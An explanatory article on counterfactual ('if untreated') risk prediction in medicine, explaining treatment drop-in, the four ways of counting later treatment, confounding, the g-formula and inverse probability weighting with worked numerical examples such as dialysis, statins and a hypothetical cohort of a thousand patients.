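# Predicting outcomes "if untreated": counterfactual risk prediction in medicine, public policy and AI

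## What does it mean to predict a risk "if untreated"?

Counterfactual risk prediction estimates how likely an event would be if people followed a stated course of action. Very often the course of action is to do nothing, such as giving no drug or imposing no lockdown. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, prefer the name "prediction under interventions" because the outcome hasn't happened yet when a doctor makes the prediction, so nothing about it is contrary to fact yet.

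The usual tool is a risk model, a formula that estimates the probability of a particular event within a set time from recorded facts about a person. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British general practitioners use it when deciding whether to offer cholesterol-lowering statins. To build such a model, statisticians collect the records of many past patients, note who had the event, and fit the formula so that its probabilities match how often the event occurred in the records.

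Doctors were treating many of those past patients, so the formula describes how people fared with whatever care they got. But a doctor who consults it usually wants to know what would happen without the treatment. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out in *Treatment Drop-in* that anyone who uses a model to choose whom to treat is assuming, knowingly or not, that its output is the risk without treatment.

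The assumption can be badly wrong. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) recounts the best-known case, a model that predicted death from pneumonia. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. The model classed patients with asthma as low-risk. They had died less often because hospitals tended to give them effective intensive care. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have deprived them of that care.

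### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make the distinction exact by giving every person two potential outcomes. Y^1 is what would happen to the person with the treatment, and Y^0 is what would happen without it. Each is 1 if the event, such as death, occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Hernán and Robins, in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), use the example of Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Suppose we knew by divine revelation that he would have lived without the operation. Then his Y^1 is 1, his Y^0 is 0, and the transplant caused his death. Without the revelation, we would know only that he died after the transplant. Nobody can be both treated and untreated at the same time, so we can observe at most one of each person's two outcomes.

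Averages over a group are easier to work with, but the risk if everyone went untreated can differ from the risk among the people who actually went untreated. Hernán and Robins give an example of a family of 20, listing each member's outcome with and without a transplant. If nobody had a transplant, 10 of the 20 would die, a risk of 50%. In fact, 13 had the operation and 7 did not, and 3 of those 7 died, a risk of 43%. The second risk is lower because the untreated members were somewhat healthier than the family as a whole.

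A risk model works with averages among similar people. Write X for the recorded facts, such as age and blood pressure, and E[Y|X] for the average outcome among people who share those facts. Because the outcome is 0 or 1, this average is simply the proportion who have the event. An ordinary model estimates E[Y|X], where Y is whatever did happen. The risk if untreated is E[Y^0|X]. The link between them is

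E[Y|X] = E[Y^0|X] − (share treated) × (average reduction in risk among the treated).

The ordinary model's prediction matches the untreated risk when nobody received the treatment or when it made no difference on average to those who did. If the treatment lowered their risk on average, the prediction is too low.

E[Y^0|X] is an estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. Luijken and colleagues want model builders to specify the patients, the moment of prediction, the interventions and how long they last, the outcome and its timeframe, and the predictors. "Untreated" is one of the harder terms to define. For example, a doctor who prescribes a statin may also urge the patient to exercise and stop smoking. Sperrin and colleagues observe that a risk "without treatment" is ambiguous until someone decides which of these interventions it excludes.

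### A thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, so any model must give them all the same risk. Of these patients, 500 have mild disease and 500 have severe disease. Their doctors can tell which is which but don't record it. Without treatment, 10% of the mild patients and 40% of the severe ones would have the event. Treatment halves the risk for both groups. The doctors treat 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones.

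| | Patients | Treated | Events in the records | Events if nobody had treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 100 | 45 | 50 |
| Severe | 500 | 400 | 120 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 165 | 250 |

The 45 events among mild patients include 5 among the 100 treated (5%) and 40 among the 400 untreated (10%). The 120 events among severe patients include 80 among the 400 treated (20%) and 40 among the 100 untreated (40%). That makes 165 events in 1,000 patients, so a model that ignores treatment will put the average risk at 16.5%. Without treatment, there would have been 85 more events, and the average risk would have been 25%.

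Excluding the treated patients and fitting the model to the other 500 doesn't fix the error. The untreated patients had 80 events, which gives an estimate of 16%, slightly less accurate than before. Treatment prevented no events in this group, so the error now has a different cause. Doctors had treated most of the sick patients, so 400 of the 500 left untreated are mild cases, compared with half of the full thousand. If the 500 treated patients had gone untreated, 34% of them would have had the event, but their records can't show this because they were treated. The average of 16% and 34% is the correct 25%.

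In the table, the treated patients had 85 events, or 17%, against 16% for the untreated, so the drug looks slightly harmful even though it halves everyone's risk. Real models can also make a treatment look harmful. PREDICT, a model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers her predicted risk to 8%. van Geloven and colleagues, who report the example, think the most likely reason is that the model leaves out earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised the risk. It would be a mistake for her to stop taking the drugs because of these predictions.

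The gap between observed risk and risk if untreated varies in practice. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) studied 710 men with prostate cancer in Turin, of whom 42.5% had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. A model that ignored the surgery underestimated the risk of metastasis for the men who had not had it. But when the researchers simulated a cohort in which no one had the operation, the proportion with metastases at five years rose only from about 6.8% to 7.4%. The rise was small partly because more of the simulated men died of something else first. The estimated effect of surgery on metastasis was also very uncertain, and "untreated" here means only "without this operation", since many of the other men received radiotherapy or hormones. The example of the thousand patients shows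 a larger gap than the study found in Turin.

### Current-practice, untreated and model-unseen risk

The 16.5% is a valid estimate of the current-practice risk, the chance of the event given the care that people usually receive. A hospital planning its beds for next year should use it. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend such models against the criticism that predictions made without causal reasoning are useless or harmful. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the chance that someone with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Someone who scores high despite standard care may need more than standard care. That seems right, but the reverse inference, that someone with a low score could manage with less care, would have sent the asthma patients home.

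The untreated risk is the relevant figure for deciding whether to treat at all. *From algorithms to action* (2022) describes it as the risk in the control group of a randomised trial. If a coin toss had decided which of the thousand patients received the drug, about half of the untreated patients would have been mild cases and half severe, and about 25% of the untreated patients would have had the event. Ordinary records can provide this figure only under strong assumptions, mainly that they contain whatever guided the doctors' treatment choices.

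Model-unseen risk is the chance of the event if people made their decisions without seeing the prediction. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, write it as E[Y|X, do(D=0)], where do(D=0) means that somebody has intervened to keep the prediction from being published. This differs from untreated risk because people may still be treated when the prediction is withheld.

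Suppose the hospital starts printing the 16.5% on each chart, together with a rule to treat anyone above 15%. All 1,000 patients then get the drug, and 125 have the event. If the hospital hides the score again, the doctors go back to their own judgement and treat half the patients, and 165 have the event. If the pharmacy runs out of the drug, 250 have the event. So the model-unseen risk is 16.5% and the untreated risk is 25%. The current-practice risk was 16.5% before the score existed, the same as the model-unseen risk, but falls to 12.5% once the doctors act on the score. Boeken and colleagues call the change a system causes in the average outcome its deployment effect, which here is a fall of four percentage points.

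### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts, usually through the decisions it informs. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. A prediction can make the predicted outcome less likely or more likely, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A high readmission score can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, while a high mortality score can lead a team to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted.

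Much of the research on performative prediction is about finding forecasts that match the outcome after people have reacted to them. No such forecast exists under the 15% rule. If the hospital announces 16.5%, the doctors treat everyone and 12.5% have the event. If it announces 12.5%, the doctors fall back on their own judgement and 16.5% have the event. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a proof from the 1950s, by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, that a self-consistent forecast must exist if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. The proof doesn't apply here because the cut-off makes the outcome jump. A prediction of untreated risk doesn't have to match what happens after people react to it. The 25% untreated risk remains correct however many patients the doctors treat, and ideally they will prevent many of the events it refers to.

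### Measuring whether a prediction is any good

A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match how often the event happens. If it gives 200 people a risk of 10%, about 20 of them should have the event. Calibration depends on which risk the model is supposed to predict. Predicting 16.5% for each of the thousand patients matches the event rate in the hospital's original records exactly, but is about a third too low for the same patients without treatment.

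Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the event above those who don't. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. *Perioperative risk scores* explains the AUC as the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who had the event a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.8 means this happens in 80 pairs out of 100, while guessing gives 0.5. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its predicted risks are half what they should be.

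The Brier score is sensitive to both. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (2024) defines it as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. A prediction of 0.8 contributes (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the person has the event and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if they don't.

### How much of the untreated world can anyone observe?

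All of these measures compare the prediction with an outcome, and for untreated risk that must be the outcome without the intervention. Medical researchers can observe many such outcomes. Half of the thousand patients did not receive the drug, and many treatments have trials with control groups. But *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) notes that cohorts in which nobody received treatment are rare and tend to be old. They may also have little relevance to current practice.

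A judge deciding whether a defendant would reoffend if released can learn from defendants whom earlier judges released, but no one observes what detained defendants would have done if released. In child welfare, families that an agency chose not to investigate provide some evidence of what happens without an investigation, but they are the families the agency was least concerned about.

A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole economy, so there is no otherwise identical economy where it left the rate alone. In an epidemic, a government's measures can also reach everyone at once, and infection creates what Hernán and Robins call interference, where one person's outcome depends on what other people do. A person's risk "without measures" is therefore undefined until we specify whether their neighbours are also living without them.

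Some forecasters, including the designers of some AI predictors, want to leave out the forecast's own influence on the outcome. They must then predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. We can observe that outcome when nobody reads the forecast, but not when it has been published and everyone has read it.

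## Which risk does a clinical model report when some patients are treated later?

In the example of the thousand patients, everyone either got the drug at the start or never got it. Real patients often begin treatment months or years after a doctor assesses their risk. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) calls this treatment drop-in. A model can take account of a drug that the patient already uses, but on the day of the prediction nobody knows who will start one later. Some past patients in the records did start one later, and how the researchers count them determines which risk the model estimates.

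### Four ways to count a later treatment

van Geloven and colleagues set out four options in 2020, adapting a framework from the European Medicines Agency's guidance on clinical trials. Suppose all the patients start out untreated and free of the event. Write T for the time until the event, V for the time until treatment starts, t for the period the prediction covers, and X for the facts recorded at the start.

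The simplest option is to ignore treatment and count every event, whether it came before or after treatment began:

P(T ≤ t | X)

This is the current-practice risk, and it suits a patient who wants to know how people like them usually fare. It applies to new patients only if their doctors treat each kind of patient about as often as the doctors in the original records did.

Researchers can instead use a composite outcome, in which starting treatment counts as an event too:

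P(min(T, V) ≤ t | X)

Here min(T, V) is the earlier of the two times. Heart researchers, for example, combine cardiovascular death, heart attacks and procedures to reopen or bypass blocked arteries into one outcome. They reason that a patient who needed the procedure would probably have had a heart attack without it. This risk also depends on how readily doctors treat patients, so the prediction for a group will be too low in places where doctors treat that group more readily than they did in the model's data.

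The "while untreated" risk counts an event only if it happens before treatment starts:

P(T ≤ t, T < V | X)

Someone waiting for a liver transplant may want to know their chance of dying on the waiting list. A model that predicts this chance will overestimate it at a new hospital if patients there get livers sooner than patients did at the hospitals where the model was developed.

Finally, the "hypothetical" risk is the chance of the event if treatment never started:

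P(T^(v=∞) ≤ t | X)

The superscript means that treatment never starts. This is the untreated risk, with "untreated" now covering the whole period. *Prediction under interventions* (van Geloven, 2024) explains that a five-year risk "if the patient decides not to use" blood pressure drugs is ambiguous because the patient could change their mind tomorrow, whereas the risk if they take none for five years is much clearer.

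A couple deciding whether to try IVF could use a hypothetical estimate of their chance of conceiving without it. This estimate still applies at clinics that offer IVF more or less readily than the clinics that supplied the data. It is the only one of the four that can inform the decision to start treatment, since the others assume that doctors will keep treating people as before. But it is much harder to produce, because researchers can't tell from the data alone whether their records include everything that guided the treatment decisions.

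### Four answers for one dialysis patient

van Geloven and colleagues estimated all four risks for 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007. The event was death and the later treatment was a kidney transplant. During follow-up, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. The model used only age and type of dialysis, because the researchers meant it as an illustration. For a 50-year-old starting hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, it gave these ten-year figures:

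| Outcome within ten years | Risk used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dying, if nobody received a transplant | Hypothetical | 59–62% |
| Dying, under current transplant practice | Ignore treatment | 43% |
| Dying before getting a transplant | While untreated | 34% |
| Being alive without a transplant | 100% minus the composite | 5% |

These figures look contradictory until we follow 100 such patients. Over ten years, 34 die before getting a transplant and 5 are still alive without one, so the other 61 must have had a transplant. There are 43 deaths in all, which means that about 9 of the 61 die after the operation and 52 are alive at the end. (The subtraction is rough, because the researchers fitted a separate model for each risk.)

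Without transplants, the 34 would still die and the 5 would still survive, because their outcomes didn't depend on a transplant. For total deaths to reach 59 to 62, 25 to 28 of the other 61 would have to die, compared with 9 when they get their transplants. So 34%, 43% and 5% are different counts of what happens to the same 100 people when transplants are available, while 59–62% is the share who would die if they were not.

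Confusing these risks can cause large errors. Some researchers have estimated deaths on liver waiting lists by censoring patients at transplant, which means treating them as if they had dropped out of the study that day. This method is meant to estimate the hypothetical risk, and it overestimated how many people actually died waiting. For the dialysis patient, the same confusion would mean reporting a risk of about 60% instead of 34%.

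A composite risk can also mislead. The dialysis study's composite curves were very similar for patients aged 50 and 70, because the 50-year-olds were less likely to die but more likely to get a transplant. A high composite risk may therefore mean either that a patient is very ill or that doctors are keen to treat them.

The 59–62% figure is less certain than its narrow range suggests. The range covers the results of four estimation methods and leaves out statistical uncertainty. Two assume that only age and type of dialysis influenced who got a kidney. The remaining two also account for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. If doctors chose healthier patients in ways these variables don't capture, all four results could be wrong in the same direction.

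### QRISK3 and statins

QRISK3, the British heart attack and stroke calculator, gives the risk for a population in which some people start taking statins later. Its output can look like a risk without statins because its developers included only people who weren't taking them at the start. However, they ignored the fact that some of those people began taking statins during the following years.

Suppose doctors offer statins to anyone with a ten-year risk above 10%. People with a certain medical profile have an 11% risk without the drug. Half of them start it soon after their assessment, and it cuts their risk by 30%, to 7.7%. If the two halves are otherwise alike, a model fitted to their records that ignores this later treatment will predict a risk of about 9.4%. A new patient with the same profile would therefore not be offered a statin, although their risk without one is 11%. The predicted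 risk would be even lower if more of the original group had started the drug, falling to 7.7% if all of them had.

These numbers are invented. The real gap depends on how many people started statins and how much the drug helped them. If few patients start treatment or its effect is small, the four risks will be close together.

A useful untreated risk doesn't have to exclude every treatment. Pajouheshnia and colleagues separate "guided" treatments, which doctors will use the model to prescribe, from "background" treatments, which patients receive anyway. For a model that guides statin prescriptions, statins are guided and aspirin can be background. Lifestyle changes such as quitting smoking are guided if doctors use the score to decide whom to advise, and background if people make them on their own.

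### Three shortcuts

Researchers usually deal with treatment in one of three simple ways, and *The risks of risk assessment* explains how each can go wrong when doctors use the model to make treatment decisions.

One shortcut is to include treatment as a predictor and set it to "no" when the doctor wants the risk without it. This gives the risk among similar people who happened to be untreated. Blood pressure drugs looked harmful in the PREDICT model for this reason, probably because patients' earlier high blood pressure was a confounder, meaning that it contributed to both the treatment and the outcome.

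Adding more predictors can create new errors. OpenSAFELY, a study of the records of more than 17 million British adults, found a lower risk of covid-19 death among current smokers than among non-smokers after adjusting for other factors, including respiratory disease, which smoking causes. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with the same lung health hides any harm smoking does by damaging the lungs. It can also make non-smokers appear to be at higher risk, because a non-smoker with lung disease is more likely to have another cause for it, such as a genetic weakness, which may also make covid-19 more dangerous. The researchers warned against reading the result causally, but policymakers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies.

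How people enter the data can also distort the result. Suppose a covid-19 app attracts both people who rarely exercise and people who have symptoms. Users who exercise a lot will then be more likely to have joined because they felt ill, so exercise will appear to raise the risk of infection. This is called collider bias, and it arises when researchers select or compare people on something that both the exposure and the outcome influence (here, using the app).

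Another shortcut is to restrict the data to untreated or treated patients. This carries the same dangers, since leaving out the treated patients is much like setting treatment to "no". Restricting the data to treated patients is especially odd when the model is meant to help decide whom to treat. A review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, a heart-lung machine, found that all 58 used only patients already on it, even though the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

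Excluding people because they were treated later is even worse. If we drop the 61 of the 100 dialysis patients who eventually had a transplant, 34 of the remaining 39 die, a risk of 87%, when the risk if nobody had a transplant is about 60%. A patient who dies in the first year can't have a transplant in the fifth, so the early deaths stay in the data while many of the long-term survivors are removed. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

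The remaining shortcut is to ignore treatment, as in the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Planning to treat low-risk patients at home meant assuming that anyone unlikely to die in hospital would also be unlikely to die at home. This was false for patients with asthma, but the model was built only from hospital patients' records, which couldn't show it.

High predicted risks can also mislead doctors. *From algorithms to action* gives the example of a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for lung cancer patients whose tumours are growing fast. A doctor might decide that these patients won't live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy, although fast-growing tumours respond better to it. The American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for risk models wouldn't catch this problem, because it lets researchers leave treatment out of their models.

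The term "treatment-naive" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Both that paper and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) use it for ordinary models that leave treatment out, while the Turin prostate cancer study used it for a world without surgery.

### How often do researchers specify the risk?

A review of models that predict death on dialysis found 16 that analysed the time until death. Van Geloven and colleagues report that five of these censored patients at transplant, which implies that they predict the hypothetical risk of death without a transplant, but none came with an explanation of what the censoring meant for the predictions. Three counted deaths after transplant, and three excluded patients who later had a transplant. There was no description of how the other five handled transplants, so readers can't tell what their predictions refer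 to.

Heart research had similar gaps. Pajouheshnia and colleagues reviewed 302 articles on cardiovascular models published up to June 2013. Of these, 30% did not mention treatment, and only three reported changes in medication during follow-up. Reporting was improving, though, with 83% of articles published after 2008 giving some information on treatment, compared with 56% of those published up to 2008.

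Many covid-19 models had the same problem. Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022), in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, examined 33 papers on such models. Of these, 21 papers (64%) recommended a model for treatment decisions although the analysis didn't suit that purpose, because 17 ignored later treatment and 4 used a composite outcome. Another 7 papers were unclear about which risk they estimated. Only 5 matched the analysis to the intended use, all with composite outcomes. No paper estimated the hypothetical risk.

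A model can target the right risk and still estimate it wrongly, as Prosepe and colleagues showed with the records of 22,251 Dutch hospital patients. They estimated the 28-day risk of death for a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, treating admission to intensive care as the later treatment. The estimated risk was 40% under current practice and 39% if no one ever went to intensive care. Taken literally, this means that intensive care slightly increased the risk of death. The researchers attribute this result to confounding. Their data lacked important measures of how ill patients were, such as oxygen levels and breathing rate, so they couldn't separate the effect of intensive care from that of the severity of the illness.

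Current guidelines only partly address these problems. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the standard checklist for reporting prediction models. Researchers who follow it describe the model's intended purpose, the treatments patients received and, "if relevant", how the analysis handled them. This improves on the 2015 version, which covered only the treatments. But no item requires researchers to state which treatments the predicted risk assumes. They could truthfully report that they ignored statins started during follow-up and never warn doctors that the predicted risk isn't the risk without statins.

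PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging a model's quality and risk of bias. The paper introduces it with the example of QR4, a newer cardiovascular calculator that helps doctors decide whether to prescribe drugs. Yet none of the tool's 34 questions mentions treatment. Users must judge whether the model's patients, predictors and outcome fit its intended use, and an alert reviewer could raise the problem there, but probably only if they had already heard of treatment drop-in.

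*The risks of risk assessment* proposes adding the estimand, including the role of treatment, to both TRIPOD and PROBAST. This may be hard to get accepted. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that a proposal to include estimands in the main reporting guideline for randomised trials failed to reach consensus, even though the idea is more familiar there. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026) finds that most available models in its field still predict how patients fare under the care they happened to receive, and warns doctors not to use them to choose treatments.

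## What must be true for records to reveal the untreated risk?

Records can reveal the untreated risk only if three assumptions hold: consistency, exchangeability and positivity. The untreated risk is then what *Causal Inference* calls identified, meaning we can write it as a formula using only things we observe.

### Three assumptions

A is 1 if a person was treated and 0 if not. X is a list of recorded facts about the person.

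Consistency means that if A = 0, then Y = Y^0. In other words, the outcome we recorded for an untreated person is the one they would have under the "no treatment" we want to predict. Consistency fails if the untreated people in the records had a different kind of "no treatment".

Exchangeability means that Y^0 ⫫ A | X, where ⫫ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among people with the same". Among people with the same X, the treated would have fared as well without treatment, on average, as the untreated did. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with a trial that gives heart transplants to a random 75% of patients in critical condition and a random 50% of the rest. The treated patients are sicker overall, but among patients in the same condition, chance alone determines who is treated. Assuming exchangeability means assuming that doctors' ordinary decisions resemble such a trial, where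 treatment is random among patients with the same X, but its probability can vary with X.

Positivity means that people of every kind have some chance of going untreated. Formally, P(A = 0 | X) > 0 for every set of characteristics X that occurs.

### From missing outcomes to observed ones

Building a model often requires more facts about each patient than a doctor will have when using it. X* denotes the predictors the doctor will enter, and X denotes the longer list, including X*, that makes exchangeability believable. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025) derive E[Y^0|X*] from the records in three steps.

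E[Y^0|X*] = E[ E[Y^0|X] | X* ]

This step is only arithmetic. The average for a group equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by their sizes.

= E[ E[Y^0|X, A=0] | X* ]

Exchangeability lets us replace everyone in a subgroup with its untreated members, and positivity ensures that there are some.

= E[ E[Y|X, A=0] | X* ]

Consistency means that the untreated members' Y^0 is the outcome in their records, so everything in the last line is observable. That line is the g-formula. It takes the risk among untreated people of each kind and averages it over everyone, treated or not, who shares the predictors X*.

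Inverse probability weighting reaches the same number by another route. Let I(A=0) be 1 for an untreated person and 0 for a treated one. Averaging I(A=0) × Y over everyone in a subgroup counts only the untreated members' events but divides by the whole subgroup, so the result is too small by a factor of P(A=0|X). Dividing by that probability corrects it:

E[Y|X, A=0] = E[ I(A=0) × Y / P(A=0|X) | X ]

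If we put this into the g-formula and average over the subgroups, we get

E[Y^0|X*] = E[ I(A=0) × Y / P(A=0|X) | X* ]

Each untreated person now counts as 1/P(A=0|X) people, standing in for themselves and for similar people who got the treatment.

### The thousand patients again

Suppose a researcher finds old ward notes that show which of the thousand patients had severe disease. X* is still the chart, which is identical for every patient, and X is the chart plus severity.

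The g-formula uses the risk among untreated patients of each kind, which was 10% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones. Half of all patients had mild cases and half had severe ones, so the untreated risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

Each weight is one divided by the chance of going untreated, which was 80% for mild cases and 20% for severe ones. An untreated mild patient therefore counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients, and an untreated severe patient as 1/0.2 = 5.

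| | Untreated patients | Their events | Weight | Patients after weighting | Events after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| All | 500 | 80 | | 1,000 | 250 |

Both methods recover the 250 events that would have happened if nobody had been treated, using only the outcomes of the 500 untreated patients. Weighting also explains why 43% of the untreated members of Zeus's family died although the risk if nobody had a transplant was 50%. Of the 8 members in stable condition, 4 went untreated and 1 of those died. Of the 12 in critical condition, 3 went untreated and 2 of those died. Each untreated member therefore gets a weight of 8/4 = 2 if stable and 12/3 = 4 if critical, which gives 2 + 8 = 10 deaths among 20 people, or 50%.

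### Predictors and confounders

Severity is a confounder here but not a predictor, because the model doesn't include it. Family history can be a predictor without being a confounder if it affects the risk but doctors ignore it when prescribing.

*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) studies cases where the research data contain a confounder that the finished model can't use. For example, a child-abuse hotline may record its calls but have no software that can analyse them while the call worker is deciding what to do. The law may forbid a model from using race, even if race affected past decisions. An organisation may also leave out a confounder to keep the model short and understandable.

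The usual practice is to discard such a confounder and fit the model to the untreated people. Coston and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. It multiplies the untreated risk at each level of the confounder by that level's share of the untreated minus its share of everyone, then adds up the results. Mild cases were 80% of the untreated patients but 50% of all patients, and severe cases were 20% and 50%. With untreated risks of 10% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones, the error is 10% × 0.3 − 40% × 0.3, or minus 9 percentage points, which is the gap between the naive 16% and the correct 25%. Guessing the severity from the rest of the chart wouldn't help, since the guess would add no information.

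The solution is to use the confounder when building the model and then average over it, as the g-formula does. But the resulting 25% is correct only where half of the patients with this chart have severe disease. At a hospital where 80% of them do, the untreated risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. For models used in a new place, Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, therefore add the assumption that people with the same X* have the same average potential outcomes in both places. An untreated-risk model can fail at a hospital whose patients differ in ways its inputs don't record.

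Putting every available variable into X would be a mistake. Boyer and colleagues warn that adjusting for a collider can destroy exchangeability, much as studying only people who used a covid-19 app could make exercise look dangerous.

### When treatment can start later

Real doctors make treatment decisions repeatedly, so all three assumptions must hold at each visit. Write A_k for treatment at visit k, and Y^(0,…,0) for the outcome if the person never has treatment. Sequential exchangeability means that, for every k,

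Y^(0,…,0) ⫫ A_k | measurements up to visit k, no treatment before visit k

Among people who are still untreated and have the same history, those who start treatment at this visit must, on average, fare the same without it as those who don't start. Positivity now means that people with every such history have some chance of remaining untreated at the next decision. Consistency applies to the measurements as well as the outcome, so a person who is still untreated must have the blood pressure they would have had under a policy of no treatment.

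Some of these measurements are both a reason for treatment and a result of it. In HIV care, for instance, a falling count of CD4 immune cells has often prompted doctors to start antiretroviral drugs. The drugs raise the count, and a low count predicts death. Evidence for Action's *Methods Notes* (2021) calls this treatment-confounder feedback and warns that ordinary regression, stratification and matching give biased results when it occurs.

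Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020) show the problem in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* with an invented cohort of 15,000 people. Because they made up every potential outcome, they know that 66% would have the event if nobody were ever treated. Their example is abstract, but we can imagine the treatment as a blood pressure drug that people may take at either of two visits. At the first visit, chance determines who takes the drug, and 10,500 people don't take it. At the second visit, doctors give it mostly to people with high blood pressure.

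| Blood pressure at second visit | Untreated at first visit | Still untreated after second visit | Events among the never-treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,300 | 630 | 567 (90%) |
| Normal | 4,200 | 3,360 | 1,008 (30%) |

Of the 3,990 people who never took the drug, 1,575 (39%) had the event. This is far too low as an estimate of the untreated risk, because doctors treated 90% of the people with high blood pressure at the second visit, leaving mainly low-risk people in the untreated group.

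The obvious correction is to average the 90% and the 30% according to how common high blood pressure was. In the whole cohort, 48% of people had it at the second visit, which gives 0.48 × 90% + 0.52 × 30% = 59%, still too low. The trouble is that the cohort includes 4,500 people who took the drug at the first visit, and only 20% of them had high blood pressure afterwards. Without the drug, high blood pressure would have been more common. The g-formula for treatment over time uses the share among people who were untreated up to that point, which is 6,300 of 10,500, or 60%:

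0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%

Weighting gives the same answer. The chance of never taking the drug was 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for people with high blood pressure at the second visit and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for the others. Each never-treated person is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so they count as about 14.3 people in the first group and 1.8 in the second. The weighted cohort has 9,900 events among 15,000 people.

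A regression that includes both treatments and the second blood pressure reading fails for a related reason. It compares people with the same second reading, but some high-risk people have normal readings only because the drug lowered their blood pressure. Among people with normal readings, 60% of those who took the drug at the first visit would have had the event if never treated, compared with 30% of those who hadn't taken it. Leaving the reading out of the regression doesn't help, because the reading was the reason for the later prescriptions. Weighting avoids both problems by using the readings to calculate the weights and leaving them out of the outcome model. Leaving them out also suits prediction, because nobody knows a new patient's future readings.

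### What doctors noticed but did not record

Exchangeability is usually the hardest assumption to defend. A doctor may treat someone who looks grey and breathless even though their chart is unremarkable. If the doctor's impression is right, the patients left untreated are healthier than their charts suggest, and the estimated untreated risk is too low. Conversely, if surgeons give scarce kidneys to patients who look fit enough for an operation, those left on dialysis are sicker than their records suggest, and the estimated risk without a transplant is too high.

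No analysis of the same records can rule this out. Exchangeability is a statement about what would have happened to treated people without treatment, and the records contain no such outcomes. Take the 400 severe patients who got the drug, 80 of whom had the event. The calculation above assumed that 40% of them would have had it without the drug, like the untreated severe patients. Other values fit the records equally well:

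| Untreated risk of the 400 treated severe patients | What the drug did for them | Untreated risk of all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nothing | 17% |
| 40% | Halved their risk | 25% |
| 60% | Cut their risk by two-thirds | 33% |

The charts, prescriptions and events are the same in all three rows. Collecting the same data on a million more patients would make each figure more precise without showing which row is true. Van Geloven and colleagues conclude that only the people who made the treatment decisions can verify such an assumption. Asking them what they looked at takes little effort, and should be done before anyone fits a model, while there may still be time to collect what is missing.

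The table is also a simple sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how the answer changes if an assumption is false by a given amount. Its main use is to find the point at which a decision would change. Suppose doctors would treat patients like these if their untreated risk were above 30%. The estimate of 25% is below that line. It would cross it if the treated severe patients had an untreated risk of more than 52.5%, about 1.3 times that of the untreated severe patients. Doctors who know how they chose whom to treat can judge whether that is plausible. (If we allow the treated patients any untreated risk at all, the records are compatible with an overall figure anywhere from 8% to 58%.)

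Researchers can also check for hidden differences with a negative control, an outcome that the treatment can't affect but that the suspected difference would. Suppose the drug takes a month to work. If the severe patients who got it had more events in the first week than those who didn't, the drug can't be the reason, and the doctors were probably choosing sicker patients. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the groups were alike, because whatever the doctors noticed might affect only later events.

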